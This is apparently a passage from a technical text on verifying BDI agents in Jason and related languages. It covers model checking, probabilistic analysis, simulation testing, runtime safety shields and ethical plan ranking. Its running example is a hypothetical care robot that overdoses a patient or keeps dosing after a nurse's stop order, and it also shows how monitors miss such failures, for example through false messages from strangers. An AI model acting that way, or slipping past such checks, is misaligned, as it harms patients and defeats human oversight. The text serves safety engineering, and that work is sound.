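With a saved state, an investigator can explain many actions by reading down the stack. For example, the robot entered a code in cycle 2 as a step in a plan for `open(cabinet)`. That plan lies on top of a plan for `dose(ana)`, a goal whose source is the nurse. The robot therefore entered the code to open the cabinet so that it could give Ana the dose the nurse had asked for.

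This explanation comes from the same stack that the interpreter uses to take the agent's next step, so it is not just a plausible story made up afterwards. A language model's written reasoning, by contrast, may not show what actually produced its output.

It is harder to explain why the robot used the keypad and not the key. The stack contains the plan Jason chose, but not the alternatives. The investigator has to test the context of each relevant plan against the beliefs saved for that cycle, then apply the selection rule, whether that is file order or a programmer's own Java code.

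The explanation also ends at the request. The nurse may have asked because Ana was in pain or because it was eight o'clock, and the robot's intentions are the same in both cases.

### Intentions that have no goal

Some stacks do not contain even a request. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* discusses a tea-making plan triggered by the belief `thirsty`. When the agent becomes thirsty, it starts an intention with no stated goal, and the purpose of having tea exists only in the designer's mind. Similarly, a robot that goes to its charging station when its battery runs low is keeping the charge above some level, but the intention does not include that goal. The paper's main objections to such plans are about engineering. For example, an agent that wants to make tea for a guest cannot use a plan triggered by its own thirst.

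There is a safety problem as well. Suppose a programmer gives the care robot a regular midday round:

```
+time(noon) : true
   <- open(cabinet); take(dose); close(cabinet); hand(ana);
      ?given(M); -+given(M+1).
```

The trigger is a belief, so `agls` returns the empty set. By the formal definition, the robot intends nothing, even while it is carrying medicine to Ana. A plan that is meant to wait for `not .intend(dose(_))` before starting another dose will therefore start it without waiting. If the nurse orders the robot to stop, `.drop_desire(dose(_))` finds no matching goal and leaves the midday intention running. The robot can still hand Ana the medicine after securing the cabinet and telling the nurse that it has stopped, because the rest of the stopping plan works normally.

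Someone watching the mind inspector could still notice the intention, because its steps and trigger are visible, but they would have to guess its purpose. Internal actions that search by goal can't infer that purpose. The programmer can fix this case by having the midday plan only set the goal `!dose(ana)`, or by adopting the proposal to tie every plan to a goal.

### Side effects that nobody intends

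Even when every plan has a goal, the agent's goals don't include everything it expects to happen. The standard example is a visit to the dentist. Ana intends to have a tooth filled and believes the filling will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the side effect or "package deal" problem: a theory of intention should not force an agent to intend everything it believes will follow from what it intends.

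The example fits Bratman's account of what intentions do. If Ana intended the pain, she would look for ways to cause it, rule out options that would prevent it, and perhaps try again if the filling didn't hurt. She does none of this, and she would accept an anaesthetic, which would prevent the pain but not the filling.

This result is harder to get in a formal logic. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) sets out Cohen and Levesque's definition of an intention as a persistent goal that the agent believes it will achieve by its own action. An agent chooses among the futures it believes possible. If Ana is sure the filling will hurt, every future she can choose that includes the filling also includes pain, so in the logic's sense she chooses the pain too.

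The persistence requirement separates the two. Suppose Ana hears about a new anaesthetic and is no longer sure that the filling will hurt. She stops choosing the pain but still chooses the filling. She did this without believing that the pain had come or that it never would, so the pain was not a persistent goal and she did not intend it.

But this works only because her belief changed. If she remains certain until the drill starts, the pain meets all the conditions in the definition. She believed that she was not yet in pain, she chose a future with pain in it until the pain came, and she believed that her own action would bring it about. Whether she intends the pain today then depends on what she learns tomorrow, so it can't be determined from her present state of mind. Meyer and colleagues describe a later logic, by Su and colleagues, that excludes side effects completely. In that logic,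 however, an agent can prefer two things together without preferring either of them.

That drawback may be acceptable. The system da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi describe in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* has a similar feature. It gives desires a strength between 0 and 1. In their example, an academic who may have to travel to a conference wants a plane ticket and a hotel room together with a strength of 0.75, but either one alone with a strength of 0. This is reasonable, since the ticket is no use to him without the room.

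Rao and Georgeff solve the dentist problem differently. In their logic, something is an agent's goal if it holds in all of the agent's "goal worlds". Each world the agent believes possible must have a matching goal world, but there can also be goal worlds that match none of these. Ana's goal worlds can therefore include one where the filling is painless, even though she doesn't believe such a world is possible. The filling happens in all her goal worlds but the pain in only some, so only the filling is a goal. The same holds for her intentions, whatever she comes to believe later.

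Philosophers care whether a harm is intended or only foreseen because the doctrine of double effect can permit a harm that someone foresees but forbid the same harm if they intend it. Rozeboom notes in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that if rational people had to intend every side effect they foresaw, critics could object that only an irrational person could meet the doctrine's condition of foreseeing a harm without intending it.

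### Which principles hold in AgentSpeak?

The side-effect problem is part of a wider question about how intentions should fit with beliefs. As da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi explain, Bratman held that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but rational to intend it without believing that one will. For example, Ana can intend to walk to the window tomorrow without being sure that she will manage it. Rao and Georgeff formalized this asymmetry thesis in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991) and extended it to goals.

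Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, took nine principles that Rao and Georgeff had based on the thesis and worked out which of them AgentSpeak(L) satisfies. To do this, they first had to define belief, desire and intention in terms of the interpreter's state. Bordini and Hübner adapted their own definitions from that work, and these are enough to settle some principles of this general kind directly:

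| Principle | In AgentSpeak, by Bordini and Hübner's definitions |
|---|---|
| The agent desires everything it intends | Holds, because `Des` includes `Int` |
| The agent can intend something without believing that it will succeed | Holds, because the belief base need not contain anything about success |
| The agent never intends what it believes it cannot achieve | Not guaranteed; a Jason robot that believes `~possible(dose(ana))` can still start the dose plan |
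| Believing something does not make it a goal | Holds, because a belief enters the belief base and only `!` creates a goal |
| The agent need not intend the known side effects of what it intends | Holds, because `agls` collects only the goals that plans respond to |

The third row is the one that can mislead an observer. When a person says they intend to do something, others can usually infer that they think it possible, but an observer can't infer this from a Jason agent's intentions unless the programmer has made it a condition in the agent's plans.

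The last row holds because a Jason agent never works out the side effects of its actions and so doesn't intend them, which should worry a safety engineer. Ana, by contrast, knows about the pain, has weighed it against the toothache and has accepted it. Suppose one dose is left in the cabinet, and the robot believes both `stock(1)` and `due(ben,evening)`. The nurse asks for Ana's medicine. The robot's only goal is `dose(ana)`, so it hands over the last dose, and Ben will go without tonight. The two beliefs that point to this harm are in the belief base, but the harm is not in any intention, so someone who checked the stack at every cycle would see only a robot doing what the nurse had asked.

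A programmer who foresees the problem can add a condition to the dose plan, such as `stock(N) & owed(R) & N > R`, where `R` is the number of doses that other patients are due before the next delivery. The robot then keeps the last dose for Ben, with the side effect that Ana goes without. For harms that nobody foresaw, an observer has to predict the effects of the agent's actions, which Jason plans do not normally state.

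## Can its choices be checked before it runs?

One way to predict what an agent will do is model checking, in which a computer explores every state the agent's program can reach. The model checker starts from the agent's initial state, works out every state that could come next, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. In each state, it tests a property the engineer has written down. If the property fails, the checker returns the steps that led to the failure, called a counterexample. If the search finishes without a failure, the property holds in every possible run of the model.

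Suppose the care robot handles two requests for medicine with its six-step dose plan. It can interleave the steps in 924 different orders. But each intention is always at one of seven points, from not started to finished, so there are only 49 combinations. The checker stores somewhat more states than that, because the dose count can depend on the order, but it does not follow each order separately. With three requests, there are more than 17 million orders and 343 combinations. With ten requests, there are about 282 million combinations, so large programs can still have too many states to check.

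### From AgentSpeak to a model checker

Existing model checkers could not take AgentSpeak programs as input, so Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (*Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, 2006) wrote software that translates them into either Promela, the input language of the checker Spin, or Java, for the checker Java PathFinder (JPF). Engineers write properties about the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and the software translates these properties into statements about the corresponding data structures.

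A search can only finish if the number of states is finite, but an AgentSpeak agent could keep gaining beliefs and events forever. Bordini and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, AgentSpeak(F), in which the programmer sets limits on nine quantities, including beliefs, pending events, plans in progress and unread messages. If a run exceeds a limit, the check stops with an error. The error can itself be useful, because it would reveal a backlog of events like the one that delayed the care robot's response to a fall.

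The Promela translation handles the oldest event first, chooses the first applicable plan in the file, and rotates among the intentions. It treats every message as trusted unless the user changes this. If a Jason programmer has replaced one of these rules with a Java function, someone has to write an equivalent for the checker, and the check is valid only if the two versions behave alike. The grammar of AgentSpeak(F) also lacks source annotations, so the plan that accepts requests only from the nurse would not translate without changes.

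Later researchers avoided writing a new translation for each language. Dennis, Farwer and colleagues designed the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) in *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages* (2008). AIL is a set of Java components from which developers can build interpreters for different BDI languages. The checker Agent JPF (AJPF) combines JPF with AIL. It runs the agent program itself and, wherever something could happen in two ways, explores both. Most of the case studies use Gwendolen, a BDI language that derives from Jason and runs on AIL.

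A result for a Gwendolen program does not automatically apply to a Jason program with the same plans. In AIL, an achievement goal stays in place until the agent believes it has been achieved, whereas Jason removes the goal when the plan ends. AIL lets developers replace its default selection functions with their own Java code, and AJPF can explore that code, though a complicated function adds states to check.

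Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) object in *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* that checking an interpreter shows how a system will operate, which may differ from the behaviour specified in the language's definition. They instead encoded the formal rules of CAN, the family of languages in which an agent tries the next plan after one fails, and proved that their encoding matches the rules. To keep the number of states finite, they excluded recursive plans, such as the plan for `at(P)` that sets the goal `at(P)` again.

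For safety, the interpreter matters more than the rules, because the robot runs on the interpreter, and Jason's published rules handle some failures differently.

### Checking choices instead of outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers should verify an agent's choices and not the results of those choices. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. The agent, on the other hand, chooses among a finite number of options. Fisher and colleagues want to show that it never chooses one that it believes will lead to something bad:

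```
B(φ → ◇bad) → □¬I(φ)
```

`B` means the agent believes something, and `I` means it intends something. `◇` means "eventually" and `□` means "always". If the agent believes that achieving `φ` will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends `φ`.

Fisher and colleagues compare checking an agent's choices with how we judge people. We regard someone as acting safely if they considered the information available and competently made the safest choice they could see. Safety arguments for aircraft usually rely on an unchecked assumption that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. With an agent, engineers can check that assumption.

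To do so, they list every perception that could reach the agent and let AJPF try all the combinations. One example is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake:

```
□( B(can_leave) → B(found) ∨ B(area_empty) )
```

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. It could still leave a person behind if its sensors missed them under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues do not count this as an error by the agent, because it made the best decision it could. If engineers can separately show that the sensors always detect survivors, the two results together imply that the robot never leaves anyone behind. Distinguishing bad choices from false beliefs helps engineers decide what to repair.

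The general formula also requires very little of a Jason agent. The care robot never works out the consequences of its actions, so it never believes that a dose will lead to an overdose. The first half of the formula is therefore false, which makes the whole formula true whatever the robot does. Engineers have to write more specific properties about beliefs the robot holds.

Even so, trying to prove a property can reveal mistakes that are hard to find by reading the program. Fisher and colleagues checked an agent that keeps a satellite on its path. They tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, the satellite would always end up on the path, but the proof failed. If a message told the satellite to move somewhere else while it was correcting its position, it could try to go to two places at once.

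### A property that holds while Ana gets a fifth dose

The obvious property to check for the original care robot is that it never adopts the guarded dose plan when the count equals the limit. Let `adopt1` be true whenever the robot has just adopted that plan. With a limit of four, the property is:

```
□( adopt1 → ¬( B(given(4)) ∧ B(limit(4)) ) )
```

It holds if only the robot's own plans can change these beliefs. The plan's context requires a count below the limit, and in the sequential reasoning cycle the count cannot change between when the robot tests the context and when it adopts the plan. But Ana can still get five doses, because the robot can adopt the plan for the nurse and then for the doctor while the count is 3. Dennis and colleagues note that Jadex, unlike AgentSpeak, also allows conditions that the agent tests at every stage of a plan.

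A better property would concern the moment when the robot hands over the medicine. An engineer could also add a counter, `handed`, to the model of the robot's environment. It starts at 3 and goes up by one each time the robot performs `hand(ana)`, whatever the robot believes. The table applies all three properties to the two schedules from the earlier example:

| Property | Doctor's request starts in round 1 | Doctor's request starts in round 4 |
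|---|---|---|
| The robot never adopts the guarded plan at a count of 4 | Holds | Holds |
| The robot never performs `hand(ana)` at a count of 4 | Holds | Fails in round 7 |
| `handed` never exceeds 4 | Fails | Fails |

The second property holds in the first schedule because both handovers happen while the count is still 3. A model checker would find the problem anyway, because it also explores the other schedule. But if the robot's timing allowed only the first schedule, the check would pass and Ana would still get a fifth dose. The third property catches the overdose in both cases because it does not depend on the robot's beliefs. Adding one number to the environment model is enough here, so engineers can check more than beliefs without modelling the whole ward. The counter is accurate only if Ana swallows what the robot hands her.

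The result also depends on which messages the model includes. Even the first property fails if the model includes a stranger who sends the robot a false count, as in the earlier example. If the engineer leaves strangers out of the model, the checker will report that the program is correct.

### Rules of the Air for an uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft needs regulatory approval to share airspace with other traffic. Pilots already have to follow written rules, so engineers can turn some of these into properties. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked a simple aircraft controller with Spin and a more advanced one, written in Gwendolen, with AJPF. Fisher and colleagues give the three rules that they checked:

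| Rule | Property |
|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on | `□( B(objectIsApproaching) → B(direction(right)) )` |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | `□( B(changeHeading) ∧ B(nearAerodrome) ∧ ¬B(toldOtherwise) → ¬B(direction(right)) )` |
| Do not taxi without permission | `□( B(taxiing) → B(taxiClearanceGiven) )` |

The first two properties can conflict. If another aircraft approaches head-on while the agent is turning near an aerodrome, and nobody has told it otherwise, the first property requires it to believe that it is heading right and the second forbids that belief. Both can hold only if the situation never arises in the model. Fisher and colleagues report that verification can reveal inconsistencies within the rules, which someone would have to resolve before programming the aircraft.

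In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties. Fifteen concern airmanship, or good flying practice, and come from interviews with experts. The agent controls a simulated aircraft through 11 phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing in at its destination. The checker found that an early version of the agent violated one requirement. The researchers traced the error, corrected the program and ran the check again.

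They also designed the agent to be easier to check. It asks each subsystem for information in turn, so the subsystems cannot flood it with reports, and this reduces the number of states. The same design would help the care robot with its backlog of events, if the robot asked the fall sensor often enough.

Checking most of the properties requires only a list of what the sensors might report. But to check that the aircraft always stays at least 500 feet from an intruder, Webster and colleagues had to model distance, time and the movement of both aircraft. They verified the rule in this model, but a real intruder that turned more sharply than the model allows could still come too close. They therefore propose comparing the model with detailed flight simulations and correcting it where the two disagree. They also assume that a remote pilot can take control at any time.

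### What is the chance that an intention succeeds?

These checks show only whether a property is true or false, so a fault that occurs once in a million runs gives the same result as one that occurs every day. *Probabilistic BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) extends the rules of CAN so that a checker can compute how likely an agent is to complete its intentions.

Under the ordinary rules, a CAN agent may choose any applicable plan and run any intention that can proceed. The extended rules give each choice a probability, and do the same for the possible outcomes of each action. The probability of a whole step is then a product:

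```
probability of a step = μ(P) × p′
```

Here `μ(P)` is the chance that the agent picks intention `P`, and `p′` is the chance of what happens next in that intention, such as the choice of a particular plan. For plans, the probabilities come from the situational values that Padgham and Singh proposed. The agent divides each applicable plan's value by the total:

```
μ(Pi) = θi(B) / ( θ1(B) + ... + θn(B) )
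```

`θi(B)` is the value of plan `Pi` given the agent's beliefs `B`. In the case study, a robot must wrap two products before they spoil. Standard wrapping is cheap but fails one time in ten, and the robot can use it only if at least three steps remain before the deadline. Premium wrapping always works. When there is plenty of time, the standard plan has a value of 2 and the premium plan 1, so the robot chooses standard wrapping with probability 2/3.

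The robot also has to decide which product to work on. One of the rules weights each intention by urgency:

```
weight = 1 / (deadline + progress)³
```

The deadline is the number of steps left before the product spoils, and progress is the number of steps already taken on the product. At the start, the deadlines are 8 and 12 steps, and progress is zero for both products. The weights are therefore 1/512 and 1/1728, which give the first product a 77% chance of being next.

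Software turns the program into a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of each move between them. The checker PRISM then computes the probability that the robot eventually saves both products. *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) repeats the study with deadlines of 10 and 14 steps, and adds the choice of when to take on a new task. The table shows the results when the robot always uses the plan with the highest value and, for the 2023 figures, takes on all waiting tasks first. When the robot doesn't save both products, it saves one and loses the other.

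| Rule for picking an intention | Both saved, 2021 | Both lost, 2021 | Both saved, 2023 | Both lost, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent first | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First in, first out | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Round robin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, weighted by urgency | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| As above, but unpacked products come first | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| As above, and the weight allows for the steps still needed | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |

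Round robin, Jason's default, always lost both products in the 2021 study and always saved exactly one in the 2023 study. The robot's program was much the same in both studies, so a designer who checked only one set of deadlines could misjudge how the rule performs. The choice of plan mattered much less. Choosing the wrapping at random according to its value, instead of always taking the better one, raised the best result only from 0.97 to 0.98.

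Archibald and colleagues conclude that random selection can work better than a fixed order. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the best random rule also accounted for how many steps each product still needed, and none of the fixed rules did. A fixed rule with that information might have done as well, but they did not test one. Randomness could also do harm. In the 2023 study, the chance of losing both products under round robin rose from 0 to 0.8 when the robot chose at random between taking on new tasks and continuing old ones.

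They then raised the failure rate of standard wrapping from 10% to 90%. Under the "most urgent first" rule, the chance of saving only the first product fell from over 90% to below 40%. Under the best random rule, the chance of saving both fell by no more than 20%. This rule made the robot switch between products more often, so it more often reached the point where only premium wrapping was possible. Part of its reliability therefore came from using more expensive bags, and the model does not include their cost.

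A designer could use PRISM to compute the chance that the care robot ever hands over a fifth dose. The designer would first have to estimate how often two requests arrive close together and how often each action fails. PRISM's arithmetic would be exact, but if staff made requests in pairs more often than the designer assumed, the real risk would be higher than the computed one.

Model size is another obstacle. The 2021 models covered a robot with two products and no new tasks arriving. They had between 19 and 697 states and took from about 52 seconds to nearly five hours to build. Archibald and colleagues consider these times acceptable because designers build the models before the robot goes into use. A ward with dozens of patients would need a much simpler model, and someone would have to justify each simplification.

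### Testing and simulation

Engineers can test a program that is too large to check exhaustively, but each test follows only one path. Failure handling makes the number of paths grow especially fast. Suppose a goal has two plans with three subgoals each, and every subgoal has two plans of three actions each. Any action can fail, and the agent may try either plan first. If the agent gives up at the first failure, there are 100 possible runs. If it tries the other plan after a failure, as CAN agents do, there are about 4.8 million.

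Testers can learn something useful without trying every path. The program in this example has only 36 actions, and a tester could make sure each succeeds in at least one test and fails in another. But a similar set of tests for the care robot could miss the fifth dose, because every action in that run succeeds and the overdose depends on when the second request arrives.

Simulation lets testers vary the timing, but many simulators cannot run an unmodified BDI program. Developers then have to write a second version of the agent, which may behave differently from the one they deploy. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs the same agent code in a simulator and in normal use. The system connects JaKtA, an AgentSpeak-style framework, to the simulator Alchemist. A discrete-event simulator keeps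 a schedule of events and jumps from one to the next. It also controls the clock and all random numbers, so testers can replay a failed run exactly.

The designer has to decide how much of an agent's reasoning counts as one event. Baiardi and colleagues compared three settings on a simulated group of 17 drones. One drone flies in a circle and sends messages to 16 followers, which should keep an even ring around it. They ran each setting 100 times with different starting positions. The table shows the results when the drones run about one reasoning cycle per second:

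| One event in the simulator | What can happen in between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A full cycle of every drone | Nothing; all drones stay in step | The ring holds |
| A full cycle of one drone | Other drones can act | The ring holds only if cycles are regular |
| One stage of one drone's cycle | A drone's readings can go out of date before it acts | The ring breaks up |

The drones' program was deliberately simple and worked only if they stayed roughly in step. This flaw did not show at the coarsest setting, which kept them in step. Jason's own simulation mode similarly runs one reasoning cycle for each agent per step. With the finest setting, the drones could hold the ring if they ran two cycles per second and their timing was fairly regular. A designer could change the program or require hardware fast enough for that rate.

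Unlike the other two settings, the finest one also added random delays to deliberation and action. Some of the extra error therefore came from slower drones, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of overlapping stages. When Baiardi and colleagues ran the same code on a desktop computer, with a separate thread for each drone, the error again did not settle. This supports the finest setting's result, although the drones' movements were still simulated and nobody tested the program on real drones.

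Testers would also need the finest setting for two care robots that share a cabinet and a dose count. If the simulator ran each robot's whole cycle before starting the other's, it would never show one robot reading the count while the other was partway through choosing a dose plan.

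## Can unsafe choices be blocked while it runs?

A check made in advance covers only the situations in the model, so some researchers add a monitor, which is software that watches the agent while it works. In run-time verification, the monitor compares the agent's events with a stated property and reports any violation. In run-time enforcement, it also intervenes. For the care robot, a verification monitor would alert the nurse that Ana has had a fifth dose, while an enforcement monitor should stop the robot from giving it.

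A monitor of this kind can never certify that the robot is safe. Ferrando and Cardoso (2022) explain in *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* that a safety property covers the agent's entire run, which may never end, and the monitor has recorded only the run so far. It can report either that the agent has violated the property or that the result is still open.

### Attaching a property to a plan

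Ferrando and Cardoso call their monitor a safety shield. The programmer writes a property, `φ`, above a plan as an annotation, `@shield[φ]`. The annotation has no effect unless someone extends the Jason interpreter. The extended interpreter attaches a shield to the intention when the agent chooses the plan, and removes it when the plan ends. The shield contains the property, the intention and a trace, `σ`, of the events observed so far.

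The agent consults its shields when it looks for relevant plans. The definition gains one condition, where `S` is the set of shields on the current intention and `σ·te` is the trace with the new event at the end:

```
RelPlans(ps, te, S) = { (p, θ) : p is in ps, {te} ⊨ TrEv(p)θ,
                        and σ·te satisfies φ for every shield in S }
```

If the event would break any of the properties, the search returns no relevant plans, and the agent is supposed to treat the goal as failed. However, the published rule for creating the failure event requires at least one relevant plan, so it does not apply in this case. Unless an implementer extends the rule, the agent may discard the goal and its intention without running any contingency plan.

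Unlike a plan's context, a shield keeps checking while the plan and its subplans run, and its property can refer to the order of events. In Ferrando and Cardoso's *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, the property can also refer to external actions, which the agent checks just before performing them.

One example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. Its fast route passes through waypoint 2, and a shield requires radiation to stay low. If the rover measures high radiation there, the shield makes the plan fail. The agent then reverses the plan's effects, here by driving back to waypoint 1, and tries its other plan, which goes through waypoint 4. It records the plans it has tried so that it doesn't repeat them. The rover measures radiation on arrival, so the shield shortens its exposure but doesn't prevent it.

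To reverse an action, the agent needs a list of opposite actions from the developer. For the care robot, the opposite of picking up a dose could be putting it back, but some actions have no opposite.

Ferrando and Cardoso also measured the overhead of shielding. Their software prepared about 1,000 plans in less than half a second. While the agent ran, the overhead was noticeable but grew only linearly with the number of steps. It was highest for nested plans, because each shielded plan inside another adds one more shield to update.

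### Suspending an intention instead of failing it

Making a plan fail is wasteful if the obstacle will soon disappear. Ferrando and Cardoso (2025) instead have the agent suspend the intention and resume it later. They also let each shield observe events from the agent's other plans and from other agents. A shield on the doctor's request for a dose could then respond when the nurse's request raises the count, which the earlier shields could not do.

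The table gives the main changes to the reasoning cycle in simplified form. `C_SusI` is the set of suspended intentions, and `rec` is a recovery shield, which holds the condition `ψ` for resuming.

| Step | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `SelAppl` | `σ′ = σ·te`, for every shield | Add the event to every trace, whichever intention it came from |
| `AddIM`, after a violation | `C_I′ = C_I \ {⟨i, S⟩}`; `C_SusI′ = C_SusI ∪ {⟨i, rec⟩}` | Suspend the intention and give it a recovery shield |
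| `RecSusI`, a new step before `SelInt` | `C_I′ = C_I ∪ {⟨i, S⟩}`, if the trace of `rec` satisfies `ψ` | Let the intention run again, with its safety shields |

Not every suspension needs a recovery shield. Suppose a plan adds the belief `b` and then sets the subgoal `!g`. The property is `□(+b → ○(+c))`, where `□` means "always" and `○` means "next", so gaining `b` must be followed immediately by gaining `c`. The belief `c` has to come from outside the plan:

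| Moment | Trace | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| The plan starts, in response to `+!t` | `+!t` | Running |
| The plan adds `b` | `+!t, +b` | Running |
| The next step is `!g`, but `c` has not arrived | `+!t, +b` | Suspended |
| Another agent supplies `c` | `+!t, +b, +c` | Resumed |
| The plan sets `!g` | `+!t, +b, +c, +!g` | Running |

This works because the shield blocks `+!g` before it enters the trace. An event from outside has already happened, so the shield can't block it. In a second example, the property is `□(+b → ○(+!g))`. After the plan adds `b`, another agent causes the belief `c` to appear and `d` to disappear before the plan can set `!g`. The interpreter then works out a recovery condition from the trace:

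```
gen(+bel)   = ◇(−bel)        gen(−bel)   = ◇(+bel)
gen(+!goal) = ◇(−!goal)      gen(−!goal) = ◇(+!goal)

ψ = gen(σ[j]) ∧ ... ∧ gen(σ[n])
```

Here `σ[j]` is the event that first broke the property, `σ[n]` is the latest event, and `◇` means "eventually". The condition is met once every event from the violation onwards has been reversed. In the example, `ψ` is `◇(−c) ∧ ◇(+d)`, so the intention resumes once `c` has been removed and `d` has been added back.

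The agent waits for `d` even though the arrival of `c` was enough to break the property. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that a recovery condition may be stricter than necessary, and that sometimes no suitable condition exists.

A more serious problem with the rules is that they leave the old violation in the trace. When an intention resumes, the agent adds the events that occurred while it was suspended to the safety shields' traces, so that the shields can detect new violations. But `+c` still comes straight after `+b`, and no later event can change that. An interpreter that followed the rules literally would find the property broken at the next check. Ferrando and Cardoso say that recovery is meant to restore the property, but they omit the proof. An implementer could erase the reversed events from the trace or start a new trace, but would then have to show that this does not hide a real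 danger.

### A dentist's appointment in JaCaMo

The prototype runs on JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with tools for programming an agent's environment. A script rewrites each shielded plan so that it checks with a monitor before every step and suspends itself if the step would violate the property. Jason's reasoning cycle is unchanged. The prototype and the formal rules are therefore separate designs, and a proof about one would not automatically cover the other.

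Ferrando and Cardoso tested it with a personal assistant that books a dentist's appointment for 15:00. The shield on the booking plan requires that 15:00 not become blocked while the plan runs. One second after making the request, the user's agent reports that 15:00 is blocked, perhaps because a friend has suggested the cinema. The assistant suspends the booking until the recovery condition is met. This condition, `◇(−blocked(15))`, means that the report is eventually withdrawn. The user's agent withdraws it five seconds later, and the assistant completes the booking.

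But the plan's first step is to send the request to the dentist, so the dentist's agent already has it when the shield intervenes. That agent will confirm the appointment even if the assistant has suspended its own intention. If the friend had not cancelled, the user would have been at the cinema while the dentist was waiting. A plan like this also needs an abort-method that withdraws the request.

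The case study shows that suspending and resuming can work in one small scenario. Ferrando and Cardoso did not report timings for the new version or compare it with agents that fail and try again.

### Where a shield would miss the fifth dose

The 2025 shields monitor beliefs and goals but no longer check physical actions. Ferrando and Cardoso dropped the action checks because the effects of actions are often irreversible, and recovering from them requires different methods in each domain. The order of steps in the care robot's plans is therefore critical.

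Suppose the programmer attaches the property `□¬(+given(5))` to the original dose plan, meaning that the count must never reach five. The plan hands over the medicine before it updates the count. If two requests overlap, the shield lets the robot hand over the fifth dose and then stops it from recording the dose, so Ana has had five doses but the count is still four. In the version that reserves a dose before opening the cabinet, the same property would stop the robot before it hands over the fifth dose.

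A shield also covers only the plans annotated with it. A shield on the guarded dose plan would not cover the pain plan, so the shield, like the limit, belongs on the shared `dispense` plan.

Under the formal rules, an event enters the traces only when the agent chooses a plan for it, so a backlog of events also delays the shields. If the robot has no plan for an event, such as `+given(4)`, it discards the event and no shield records it. The shield on the doctor's request would then miss the change made by the nurse's request, unless the programmer added a plan for `+given(N)` that does nothing. Ferrando and Cardoso assume that the agent can observe every event that matters to a shield. They list partial observation and shields shared by several agents as future work.

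A suspended intention may also wait forever. Suppose the property on the dose plan is `□¬(+allergic(ana))`, and the nurse reports an allergy while the robot is at the cabinet. The recovery condition is met only if the nurse withdraws the report, which will probably never happen. The robot is right not to hand over the medicine, but it has left the cabinet open and is still holding the dose. The programmer should set a time limit after which the intention fails and a contingency plan makes the cabinet safe.

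Finally, the property itself is easy to write incorrectly. The rover's shield has the property `G(+rad(low))`, where `G`, like `□`, means "always". Read literally, it requires *every* event to be a report of low radiation, so the rover's first subgoal would violate it. `□¬(+rad(high))` expresses the requirement that Ferrando and Cardoso describe.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Shields are most useful when the agent can safely stop. An aircraft low on fuel cannot, and it may have nowhere to land without some harm. For such cases, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that ranks its plans by the ethical rules they would break and chooses the least bad one.

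*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the method in detail. Their agent language, Ethan, extends Gwendolen. They assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical and that engineers have already verified them. The agent requests new plans from a separate planner if no ordinary plan is available or if it has tried them all. The planner labels each new plan with the rules it might break. Each rule has a rank, and breaking a higher-ranked rule is more serious.

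Let `S1` and `S2` be the sets of rules that plans `p1` and `p2` might break. In essence, `p1` is more ethical than `p2` if either of these conditions holds:

1. `S2` contains a rule with a higher rank than any rule in `S1`.
2. At some rank, `S1` contains fewer rules than `S2`, and the two sets match at every higher rank.

If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they count as equal. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

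| Landing site | Rules the plan might break, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with people | Do not hit people (5); do not fly below 500 feet (2) |
| Field with power lines | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4); do not hit objects on the ground (3); do not fly below 500 feet (2); do not damage the aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4); do not fly below 500 feet (2) |

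Landing in the field with people is the worst option because it breaks the rule with rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but only landing in the field with power lines breaks a rule with rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

Dennis and colleagues verified a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent first turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing. The model checker AJPF explored every combination of these plans succeeding or failing, with the intruder free to appear or disappear at any point. One of the four properties was:

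```
□( B(concern(φ3)) → B(others_violate({φ3, φ4})) )
```

`φ3` is the rule against hitting objects on the ground, and `φ4` is the more serious rule against hitting aircraft. The agent chooses a plan that might break `φ3` only if every untried alternative might break `φ3` or `φ4`. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

These four properties do not quite show that the agent makes the best choice. For example, returning to base might break only `φ4`, while an emergency landing might break `φ4` and two other rules. An agent that wrongly preferred the emergency landing would still satisfy all four properties, because both plans would break `φ4`. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of this kind can show that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

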